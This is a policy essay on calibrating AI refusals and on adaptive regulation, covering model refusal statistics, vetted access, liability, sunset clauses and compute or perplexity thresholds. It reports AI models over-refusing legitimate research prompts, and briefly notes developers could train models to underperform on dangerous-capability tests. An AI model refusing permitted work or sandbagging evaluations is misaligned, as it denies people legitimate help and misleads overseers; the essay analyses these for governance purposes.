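Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished between the targets. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts about ordinary proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 had already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets. The only gain was on the middle group, where refusals rose from 91.5% to 96.2%.

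The last column assumes that refusing the third group is correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that asked for something harmful with no legitimate research purpose, and Gemini refused these 96% of the time. Someone who thinks scientists should get help with toxins could therefore consider Gemini better calibrated than Grok, despite the table. DeepSeek V3.2's perfect record on ordinary proteins doesn't show good calibration, because it refused only about 1% of the clearly harmful prompts.

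Results also depend on the task and on how the tester reaches the model. *Permission Denied* found that OpenAI's security filter flagged 43 of 801 trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes stopped one attempt at a task while allowing an identical one. *MobileCybench* (2026), which has AI agents look for security flaws, reached the same model through different software and recorded no refusals in 91 runs. It recorded refusals in 42 of 99 runs with Claude Opus 5, though the model still reproduced the flaw in seven of those. Looking for flaws can serve attack or defence, so some of these refusals may have been correct. A regulator comparing companies will have to specify the requests, the means of access and the unit of measurement.

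### Vetted access

A penetration test, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, uses much the same methods as a criminal attack. The difference is who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't tell from the request. Vetted access supplies this information by checking users in advance.

Suppose allowing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one. The system should then block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. A request from the general public with a 0.5% chance would be blocked. If vetting makes dangerous users 100 times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.005%, and the system can allow the request without anyone changing their view of how bad it would be to allow a dangerous one.

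OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, which enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was available only to certain American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign ones.

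Vetting lets the vendor decide who gets access. A hospital's security team can probably prove its identity more easily than an independent researcher can, and a researcher who has criticised the vendor may worry about applying. The vendor can also have a stake in the field it restricts. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its own specialists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that it was investigating promising results for nine protein targets. Outside scientists who asked Fable for similar help got the weaker model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic set the line to protect its own drug research, but a less scrupulous company could use the same arrangement that way.

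Some users need a model's results but not direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never gives the model instructions, which leaves much less room for misuse. Such a product could serve thousands of organisations that would never pass a strict vetting process. However, it can't help with tasks the vendor didn't anticipate, which make up much of original research.

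Vetting fails when someone steals an approved account or lies convincingly, which matters most if misuse is the larger danger. If the vendor's power is the larger danger, it is better to have someone else decide who gets access. A professional body or public agency could certify users under published criteria, and every vendor would accept its certificate, much as pharmacies accept a doctor's licence. Vendors could still suspend accounts they caught being misused. A single certifier would have considerable power, so applicants would need several to choose from or a right to go to court.

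### Liability for harmful answers alone

The law mostly pushes AI companies towards refusing more. Since August 2025, several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide or helped to plan it. These lawsuits concern vulnerable users rather than deliberate misuse, but they also give companies a reason to refuse more. A company can reduce its legal risk by having its chatbot refuse more questions about mental health, and a person who then goes without useful advice is unlikely to sue.

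Pressure against refusing too much comes mainly from customers and critics. It worked quickly on Fable's hidden safeguard, whose opponents were well known and had large audiences. It will probably work less well when the people affected don't know that a better answer was possible, or when every company faces the same lawsuits and all become equally cautious.

Legislators in the United States would have difficulty forcing AI companies to answer requests. In 2021, Texas passed a law that barred large social media companies from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court but indicated that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about what to display. AI companies would probably claim similar protection for a model's refusals, though courts might treat a chatbot differently.

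Liability changes which requests a company blocks. Suppose allowing a dangerous request does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The company should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it pays for all the harm from the dangerous requests it allows, but loses only a tenth of the harm its wrong blocks do to users, it will act as if the ratio were 1,000 and block anything above about 0.1%. If it instead pays for only a thousandth of the harm from dangerous requests, and its losses from wrong blocks stay the same, the two errors are equally expensive for it. It will then block only requests that are more likely than not to be dangerous. Liability corrects this underblocking but can cause overblocking.

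A negligence standard should work better than automatic liability for every harmful answer. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. Courts would be making the same comparison as in the threshold formula if they counted wrong blocks as part of the burden of a stricter classifier. In practice, a jury would see one injured person and none of the thousands whom a stricter system would have refused. The same one-sided blame made drug regulators cautious. Liability is also weakest against the worst misuse, because no company could pay the damages from a pandemic.

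### Reporting both error rates

If companies had to publish their wrongful refusals as well as the misuse they failed to block, courts and customers could see both. Europe has a partial precedent in the Digital Services Act, which requires online services that use automated content moderation to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. That requirement was meant for users' posts rather than a chatbot's answers, but it would be easy to copy.

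Wrong blocks are fairly easy to measure. A company can take a random sample of blocked requests, remove personal details, and have outside experts judge them. Misses are much harder to find. In the example of a million requests, the system allows 989,906, of which five are dangerous, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would probably contain none. An independent laboratory would have to estimate the miss rate by sending its own test requests, kept secret so that companies couldn't train their classifiers on them.

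Companies could improve their figures by redefining what counts as an error. Anthropic intends to block molecular design, so it might count a block on a drug researcher as correct. The regulator should therefore define which requests are harmless. It should also require companies to report how often they block harmless requests, separately for groups such as biologists and security workers, because an overall average can hide a very high rate in one profession. It should probably publish only broad figures on harmful requests that get through, since attackers could use a detailed list to choose a system.

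Reporting works whether the risk is refusing too much or allowing misuse, because it doesn't assume which rate is too high, but it doesn't make anyone act. A company that published a wrong-block rate of 30% for biologists might lose a few customers and change nothing.

### Appeals and recalibration

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.2, invites people to report mistaken blocks through a feedback button. It says these reports help the company narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't set a deadline for replies or promise a decision on individual cases. The page also says that, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model has answered, including in biology. A user may therefore be charged for a request that was blocked by mistake.

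A proper appeal would give the user a reason, a decision by a person within a fixed time, and a refund if the block was wrong. This would be too slow for a single question during the working day, but it would suit repeated blocks, where one decision could settle how the system treats a laboratory's work for the next year. The reasons would have to be fairly general, because an attacker could file appeals to learn exactly what the system blocks.

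Appeals alone would gradually loosen a classifier, since users don't appeal when the system helps them too much. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by letting people contest a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported, as well as a decision to remove one. An AI company could similarly be required to respond to outsiders who report dangerous gaps in its safeguards. Anthropic already invites security researchers to submit ways around Fable's hacking safeguards. If it had to answer these reports and users' appeals by the same deadline, neither group would have an advantage.

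Even an accurate classifier needs regular recalibration, because the harm from a miss changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw just before then would have been very valuable to attackers. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same answer adds nothing. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so the threshold a developer sets at launch could be badly out of date within a year.

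At each recalibration, a regulator could require a company to publish the cost ratio it uses in each field and test whether its probabilities are right. If they are, about one in a hundred of the requests it rates at 1% should prove dangerous. Checking a threshold of 0.01% would take far more data, because even 10,000 requests at that level would contain only about one dangerous case. The regulator would therefore find the strictest filters, such as those for biological weapons, hardest to check and would have to rely more on expert judgment there.

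If each company sets its own ratio, it decides privately how much research to give up to prevent one attack. A public body could set the ratio instead, perhaps at 10,000 for biology and 100 for ordinary hacking, and let companies choose how to meet it. It could raise the ratio if attacks increased, and lower it by the same procedure if defences improved or wrong blocks proved more harmful than expected. The main risk is false precision. Nobody knows whether the right ratio for biology is 10,000 or a million, and a million would make the threshold for refusal a hundred times lower.

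## Limits and triggers that can move both ways

An adaptive rule comes with a plan for how it will change. A classifier that a company recalibrates every year is a small example, and governments can plan changes to release delays, licensing thresholds and limits on training in the same way. The plan has to specify what officials will measure, which result triggers a change, who may make the change, how far they may move the rule, and in which directions.

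Suppose a law makes developers wait before they publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. Officials measure the share of serious software flaws that organisations repair within 30 days. If the share falls below 60%, an agency may lengthen the wait by a month. If it rises above 80%, the agency may shorten the wait by a month. The wait cannot exceed six months. Between 60% and 80% the wait stays the same, which stops small fluctuations from repeatedly changing it. Without the 80% trigger, the agency could only lengthen the wait, however often officials reviewed the rule.

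### The bank buffer of March 2020

Banking has a rule of this kind, which officials have both tightened and loosened. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors in Basel designed the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of shareholders' money that banks build up in booms and can use in a slump. If the buffer is 1%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted loans needs another £1 billion of capital.

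The main measure is the ratio of credit to national income. The Basel guide suggests no buffer until the ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, then one that rises to 2.5% as the gap reaches 10 points. National authorities set the buffer. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, because raising capital takes time, but a cut applies at once.

The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% by the end of 2018 and planned to reach 2% in December 2020. On March 11, 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut the buffer to zero and expected this to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The buffer had reached 2% by July 2023.

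An automatic formula would probably have done worse. National income collapses in a slump, which pushes up the ratio of credit to income, so the formula could have required more capital at the worst time. But discretion failed in the United States, which had never raised its buffer above zero and so had nothing to release in March 2020. Few officials want to restrain lending in a boom. Several countries have since decided to keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times, which leaves room to move it either way.

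### How far to let a developer experiment

Supervisors can inspect a bank's loans, but a regulator usually knows less about a new AI system than the company building it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this problem. A technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which at the start. A developer raises the technology's level, which might stand for a model's size or its number of users, in steps that can't be undone. The developer learns privately as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

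An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the technology is safe, and l its level. The public gains 10l from a safe technology and loses l² from a dangerous one. The developer enjoys the same gain but bears only half the loss. Their expected benefits are:

- Public: 10pl − (1 − p)l², which is largest when l = 5p/(1 − p)
- Developer: 10pl − (1 − p)l²/2, which is largest when l = 10p/(1 − p)

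If p is 50%, the public would like development to stop at level 5, and the developer would like to reach level 10.

The best rule lets the developer proceed freely up to level 5 and forbids anything beyond it. If the developer learns nothing, the public's expected benefit is 12.5. No rule can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing, and level 5 is then the best the public can do. If the developer gets bad news and stops early, the public gains, because a company that bears only half the harm will stop only when the public would also want it to. Private information can therefore raise the expected benefit above 12.5 but can't lower it.

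In the 2024 version of the model, the regulator also values revenue, so it charges a fixed entry fee equal to everything the developer expects to gain if it learns nothing. Because the developer has already paid, the fee doesn't affect its later decision to stop. In the example, the fee would be about 22, and the limit would rise from 5 to about 6.7 because the regulator now collects the developer's gain. A government that takes a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China has a similar reason to permit more of them. In a version dated November 2025, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave revenue out of the regulator's aims, and there is no fee.

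Many economists would prefer a tax on each step to a ban. A tax of 2.5 per level would also make the developer stop at level 5, as long as p stays at 50%. But the developer will go further if it becomes more confident. The table shows how confident it must be to reach each level under the tax, and how confident the public would want it to be. In the worst case, warnings reach the developers of dangerous technologies just often enough that a developer who hasn't received one is just confident enough to continue. The last column gives the share of dangerous technologies that would reach each level in that case.

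| Level | Developer's required confidence | Public's required confidence | Dangerous technologies reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 75% | 80% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 95% | 7% |

The developer and the public disagree by only a few percentage points, but the harm grows with the square of the level. If the highest possible level is 100, the public loses an average of 176 under the tax, while the hard limit guarantees it a gain of 12.5. The possible loss grows as the highest level rises. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern "weak optimism" and expect it wherever harm is rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster makes a company slightly more confident. A tax that rises steeply enough with the level would also protect the public, and a hard limit is the extreme case of such a tax.

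The limit should change when the regulator's own beliefs change. In the example, the best limit rises from 5 to 7.5 if the regulator's estimate of p rises to 60%, and drops to 3.3 if the estimate falls to 40%. These figures ignore what the regulator expects to learn later, which the full model counts. The developer's stated confidence should not change the limit, because a developer who is 60% sure and one who is 90% sure both want a higher limit and would both claim to be 90% sure. A developer can still submit test results, but the regulator should rely on them only as far as it can check them.

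Drug trials already work much like this, since a company may test a drug on more people only after regulators have seen the results from fewer. The "regulatory sandboxes" in which Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on a limited number of customers are similar. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a review by Hilary Allen that found some financial regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms they admitted. In the model, any subsidy below the limit does harm, because it encourages a developer to continue after bad news.

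### When the regulator is the one who errs

These results depend on several assumptions. The most important is that the developer wants to go further than the regulator, and another is that the regulator represents the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a type of rule rather than a particular limit, and they accept that officials may set limits too strictly, as critics say of drug trials, or too loosely, as critics say of AI.

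Suppose the regulator in the example overestimates the harm from a dangerous technology by a factor of two, and the developer's view of the harm is right. The best limit would have been 10, which gives the public an expected benefit of 25, compared with 18.75 at the regulator's limit of 5. That difference is modest while nobody knows whether the technology is safe. But if the developer finds out that it is safe, stopping at 5 instead of 100 deprives the public of 950 in benefit. The limit was designed not to depend on this kind of private knowledge, so it can't correct the regulator's mistake.

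The remedy is for the regulator to learn faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a hard limit sacrifices little when the regulator learns quickly, because the regulator soon moves the limit to about the right place. Drug regulators can learn quickly from randomised trials. An AI regulator may learn little unless it pays for its own tests, and outsiders can check its beliefs only if it publishes them.

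A limit set by the government does nothing if the government wants to go further than the developer, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance. To restrain the government, the limit would have to come from a statute that courts enforce.

A company can also err in both directions at once, by building more powerful AI than the public would like while giving too few people access to it. The model has only one scale, so it can't represent this. A plausible answer is to cap development, set a minimum level of access, and let officials adjust each separately, but the proofs don't cover this combination.

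### The European Union's powers of revision

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) audited eight European Union digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria. The criteria cover what data regulators collect, which events start a revision, who may propose one, and how the rules can change. About three-quarters of the laws require some data on their own effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires monitoring in real time. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make revision optional. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators for judging performance. In all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision.

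The audit measures what the laws provide for, not how often they change. In 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act by the slow route of new legislation, less than two years after passing the original. According to Euronews (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education from summer 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of high risk. A legislature under enough pressure can evidently change a law without a formal trigger, but it is then hard to tell whether evidence or lobbying caused the change.

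The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems, under its first paragraph, and remove them, under its third. Schrepel also writes, mistakenly, that the article lets the Commission add uses "but not to remove them". The Commission makes either change through a delegated act, a measure that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

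The conditions for adding and removing uses are less balanced than the procedure. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the systems already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Suppose officials score risks out of 10, the least risky use on the list scores 6, and anything above 2 is significant. A new use that scores 4 can't join the list. But if the risk of a listed use falls to 4, the Commission can't remove it, and could arguably add the new use because it is now as risky as one on the list.

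Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which exempts some systems in the listed areas, is also uneven in how those exemptions can change. The Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" to widen or narrow them, but only narrowing is compulsory, since the Commission "is empowered" to widen them and "shall" narrow them when protection requires it. A 2026 amendment works in the opposite direction by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where the Act may relax duties for AI in certain products because other EU laws already protect people equally well.

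The powers in Articles 6 and 7 therefore work in both directions, but neither is a two-sided rule. A more even Article 7 would set one level of risk, and the Commission would list any use above it and remove any use below it. Legislators who think missing a harm is worse than overregulating could set that level low.

### How a compute threshold ages

Even a balanced procedure will fail if it relies on a bad measure. Several AI laws use training computation as their measure, because officials can estimate it before anyone tests the model. California's SB 1047, passed by the state legislature in 2024, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the cost threshold could have changed only with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised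 models might be just as dangerous.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost limit. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

The figure was already out of date by the end of 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The post calls the disclosure bad news for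 proposed treaties that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the figure.

A limit set at a fixed number of training operations loosens over time because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. A cost limit loosens for the same reason, and also when chips get cheaper. But a fixed operation limit can also become too strict. As computing power spreads, ordinary companies will train models above 10^26 operations that are far behind the frontier and add little danger. Changing the number can't fix both errors, since raising it exempts more of the dangerous models that were trained efficiently,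 and lowering it catches more harmless ones.

Computation is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations works partly this way, because the Commission can also designate models below it and can change the figure by delegated act. A regulator worried about concentration would need a different measure, such as one company's share of all the computing power available for training.

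### If-then commitments and limits on capability

Many developers have promised to base safeguards on what a model can do rather than how they trained it. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test for such an ability with an uplift trial, in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack.

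In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany objects that these commitments don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide privately what is safe enough. Skladany proposes that legislators pass triggers now that take effect as AI develops. For example, if evidence shows that AI harms children's education, the law would restrict children's access to AI, and if it shows that AI helps, the law would increase public funding for it. That trigger works in both directions, but most of Skladany's proposals for AI models themselves only tighten as the models become more powerful.

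If-then commitments usually have the same gap, because they don't state when a safeguard may end. A company could add an end condition. For example, it might restrict a model's hacking skills until an equally capable model has been publicly available for six months, or until defenders have repaired most of the flaws the restricted model can find. A similar condition for biological weapons might not be met for many years.

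In November 2026 the leading companies proposed limits on capability itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Each company would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than the amount of computation, because much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

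In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published the company's own figures, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would push companies to rely more on that later stage of training. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI has units of constant size. A fall in perplexity from 8 to 7 might mean far more, or far less, than a fall from 7 to 6, so companies can't make each step equally safe by making it equally large. They would have to test what models can do at each step.

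A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures and human abilities improve. Altman didn't explain what would lower them. If a company found that its monitoring was weaker than it had believed, it could at least stop using the model internally, though it couldn't undo the training.

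The same day, according to Landymore, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. An internal waiting period matters because a trigger tied to public release can come too late. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, the latest well ahead of its best public one.

If concentration is the larger danger, limits that the leading companies agree among themselves could make it worse. The companies would decide when anyone could move ahead, and could keep using their strongest models while the public waited. An outside body could reduce this risk by setting the limits and giving independent researchers access to any model that a company uses internally.

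### Gaming, discretion and reactions to the rule

Once a measure determines how strict a rule is, companies have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could stop training just below a threshold, or train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Using several measures makes this harder, but how a regulator combines them can bias the rule in one direction. Suppose it has three independent measures, and each gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If any one alarm is enough to tighten the rule, the regulator will tighten it wrongly 27% of the time. If it requires two of the three, this falls to about 3%. Requiring two would still detect 97% of real dangers if each measure detects 90%. The regulator should loosen the rule on the same basis, when two of the three show that the danger has passed.

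Companies also complain that they can't plan around a rule that keeps changing. Skladany answers that triggers written in advance give them more certainty than they have now, when a new law could pass at any time. This is true if the law also fixes the size of each step and the notice period. The notice period can differ between tightening and loosening. Banks get a year to build up their buffer and may use it at once, but a regulator that discovers a model can help design a pandemic can't wait a year to restrict it. The law could let the regulator tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but require it to justify the change within weeks under the ordinary procedure and standard of evidence.

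Emergency powers give officials more discretion, which is the usual objection to adaptive rules. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which supports such rules, lists insufficient oversight among their risks. The bank buffer suggests that removing all discretion would be a mistake, because no formula accounted for a pandemic. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to start a decision process with a proposed outcome, from which officials could depart in either direction if they published their reasons. The US Commerce Department had no such trigger and published no reasons when it cut off Fable by private letter.

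People may also react to the rule in ways that change the risk. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* discusses circumvention and political backlash. A company facing a strict limit at home might train its models abroad or fund a campaign to repeal the limit. The paper recommends that regulators prepare to cope with a danger and also try to prevent it, so that people have some protection if a company evades the rule.

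Companies' reactions to a rule can also distort the evidence. If more reported incidents lead to stricter rules, companies will be tempted to report fewer, and a regulator may mistake the drop in reports for greater safety and loosen the rule. The regulator should rely as far as possible on data that the companies don't control, such as reports from hospitals or insurers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit resists one kind of manipulation, in which a developer pauses in the hope that the regulator will offer easier terms to get it to resume. Because the regulator is more cautious than the developer, it can infer that a developer who stops early has probably seen something that would make the regulator stop too.

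Adaptive rules work least well for a disaster that could happen only once, because officials can't wait for incidents and then adjust. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators first specify the extreme outcome they fear and then work through scenarios that could lead to it. For an engineered pandemic, the trigger would have to come before any attack, such as novices succeeding in a simulation. For an AI-enabled seizure of power, it might be an army unit adopting systems that outsiders can't inspect.

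## Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

A trigger needs a measure that officials trust, and for many AI risks nobody has one yet. Legislators who can't agree on what would count as evidence can still agree on a date. A sunset clause ends a law on that date, for example after three years, unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires somebody to evaluate the law by that date but leaves it in force.

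### How expiry moves the burden

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The difference is large because passing a bill is hard. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills, so a permanent law can survive with 41 supporters, while a temporary one usually needs 60 to be renewed.

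Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, want AI rules to expire by default so that supporters of the rules have to justify renewal with evidence. They also propose sunrise clauses, which delay the start of a law until certain conditions are met, such as the agency having staff who can judge the documents companies must file. They doubt that American legislators will adopt either, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

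Gersen argues for temporary laws largely because a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since the first. Their first judgment is likely to be wrong when a danger is new, and fear after a disaster can distort it. A permanent law is better when the first judgment is likely to be right.

In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets don't bring the benefits their supporters expect and that they harm the political process. Each deadline also gives interest groups another chance to lobby. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Gersen accepts that legislators might gain more from a series of short deals with interest groups than from one lasting one.

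### Expiry moves a law in one direction

A sunset clause always moves the law towards its fallback state. Suppose a legislature bans publishing the weights of models with strong hacking skills, and the ban ends after three years. The fallback state is unrestricted publication. Expiry corrects the mistake if the ban was too strict, but it removes the existing protection if the ban was too narrow because misuse was even more dangerous than legislators thought.

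Expiry can work against people who fear concentration. If a law made leading companies give outside researchers access to their best models, its expiry would let the companies decide whether to keep giving that access. A sunset clause protects against a reversal of risk only if people could tolerate the situation after expiry when the opposite danger is larger.

The fallback also determines who has bargaining power at the deadline. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on the permanent policy that applies if a temporary law expires, and on whether key legislators find that policy acceptable. For example, a legislator who rates the present law at 7 out of 10 and the fallback at 2 will accept a renewal worth only 3. A colleague who rates the fallback at 7 can hold out for something better than 7, and will probably get concessions.

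### What reviews have achieved

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. The law set dates on which state regulatory boards, such as those that license occupations, would close unless legislators voted to keep them. Thirty-six states passed broad sunset laws, but by 1992 only 22 still used them. Gersen reports that the reviews required a lot of work from agencies and legislative committees for benefits that seemed uncertain or small.

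The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Later evidence from licensing supports this. In 2015 Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

Counting abolitions may understate the effect of sunset review, because a board that fears closure may change its behaviour. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives legislators influence over boards the executive would otherwise dominate. But politicians can also use it for unrelated purposes. In 2017 the Texas medical board, which licenses doctors, was due to close. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held back the bill that would have saved it to force a special session on other matters, including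 which bathrooms transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the board in that session.

Reviews without expiry have a mixed record too. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. But they may have chosen rules they already wanted to change, and the 90% includes clarifications, which are much easier than abandoning a policy.

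There is still good reason to review rules after they take effect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) cites a study of 13 environmental regulations in which companies complied differently than the agency had predicted in nearly 70% of cases. The paper proposes that agencies state what they will measure when they issue a rule, then revisit the rule at scheduled, nonbinding reviews. It cites American air-quality standards as a partial model, but notes that those reviews follow a fixed schedule rather than changes in conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed its five-year deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue to make it finish. A review clause in an AI law would need a similar right to sue, or officials could ignore it.

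### Renewal: American surveillance powers

Congress created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an end date. The section let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search without a warrant.

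Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new end date. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had started tightening its procedures before 2024, so the renewal can't account for the whole drop, but the approaching deadline probably gave the bureau a reason to act.

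In April 2026, legislators from both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reported that Congress extended the surveillance power by only ten days. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to temporarily lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed as a result. The power lapsed on June 12.

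Collection continued despite the lapse. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. After that, they must generally return to the older procedure and show a court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Even this fallback may not take effect, since six days before the lapse two Senate committee chairmen urged the administration to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. As of mid-November, Congress had not settled whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

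A different surveillance power is better evidence that a deadline can help. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision the agency relied on expired on June 1, 2015, so supporters of the programme needed Congress to vote for it again. The next day, Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection. The sunset worked because damaging evidence had become public two years earlier, and because even many defenders of the programme preferred a narrower version to none.

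### Lapse: the assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell those they already owned. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban lapsed that September. A permanent ban would have been much harder for opponents to end, because they would have had to repeal it against a Senate majority.

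The deadline also came before the evidence was clear. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, reported in 2004 that it was too early for a firm judgment, partly because so many of the old magazines were still in circulation. Any effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best.

Companies have sold millions of the rifles since the ban lapsed in 2004. Congress could restore the ban with one vote, but it would struggle to reverse the practical effect of the lapse. If a new ban exempted existing weapons, as the old one did, it would leave far more of them in private hands than in 2004.

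### Deadlock: a law that almost everyone supports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share warnings about cyber threats with each other or the government. It had a ten-year term. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Stopgap funding bills have extended them since, most recently to December 11, 2026.

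The Act has wide support in both parties, and in 2025 a House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that one senator, Rand Paul, has blocked a long renewal. Paul chairs the responsible committee and wants an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The deadline has given him leverage over a different issue, much as a sunset deadline did in Texas.

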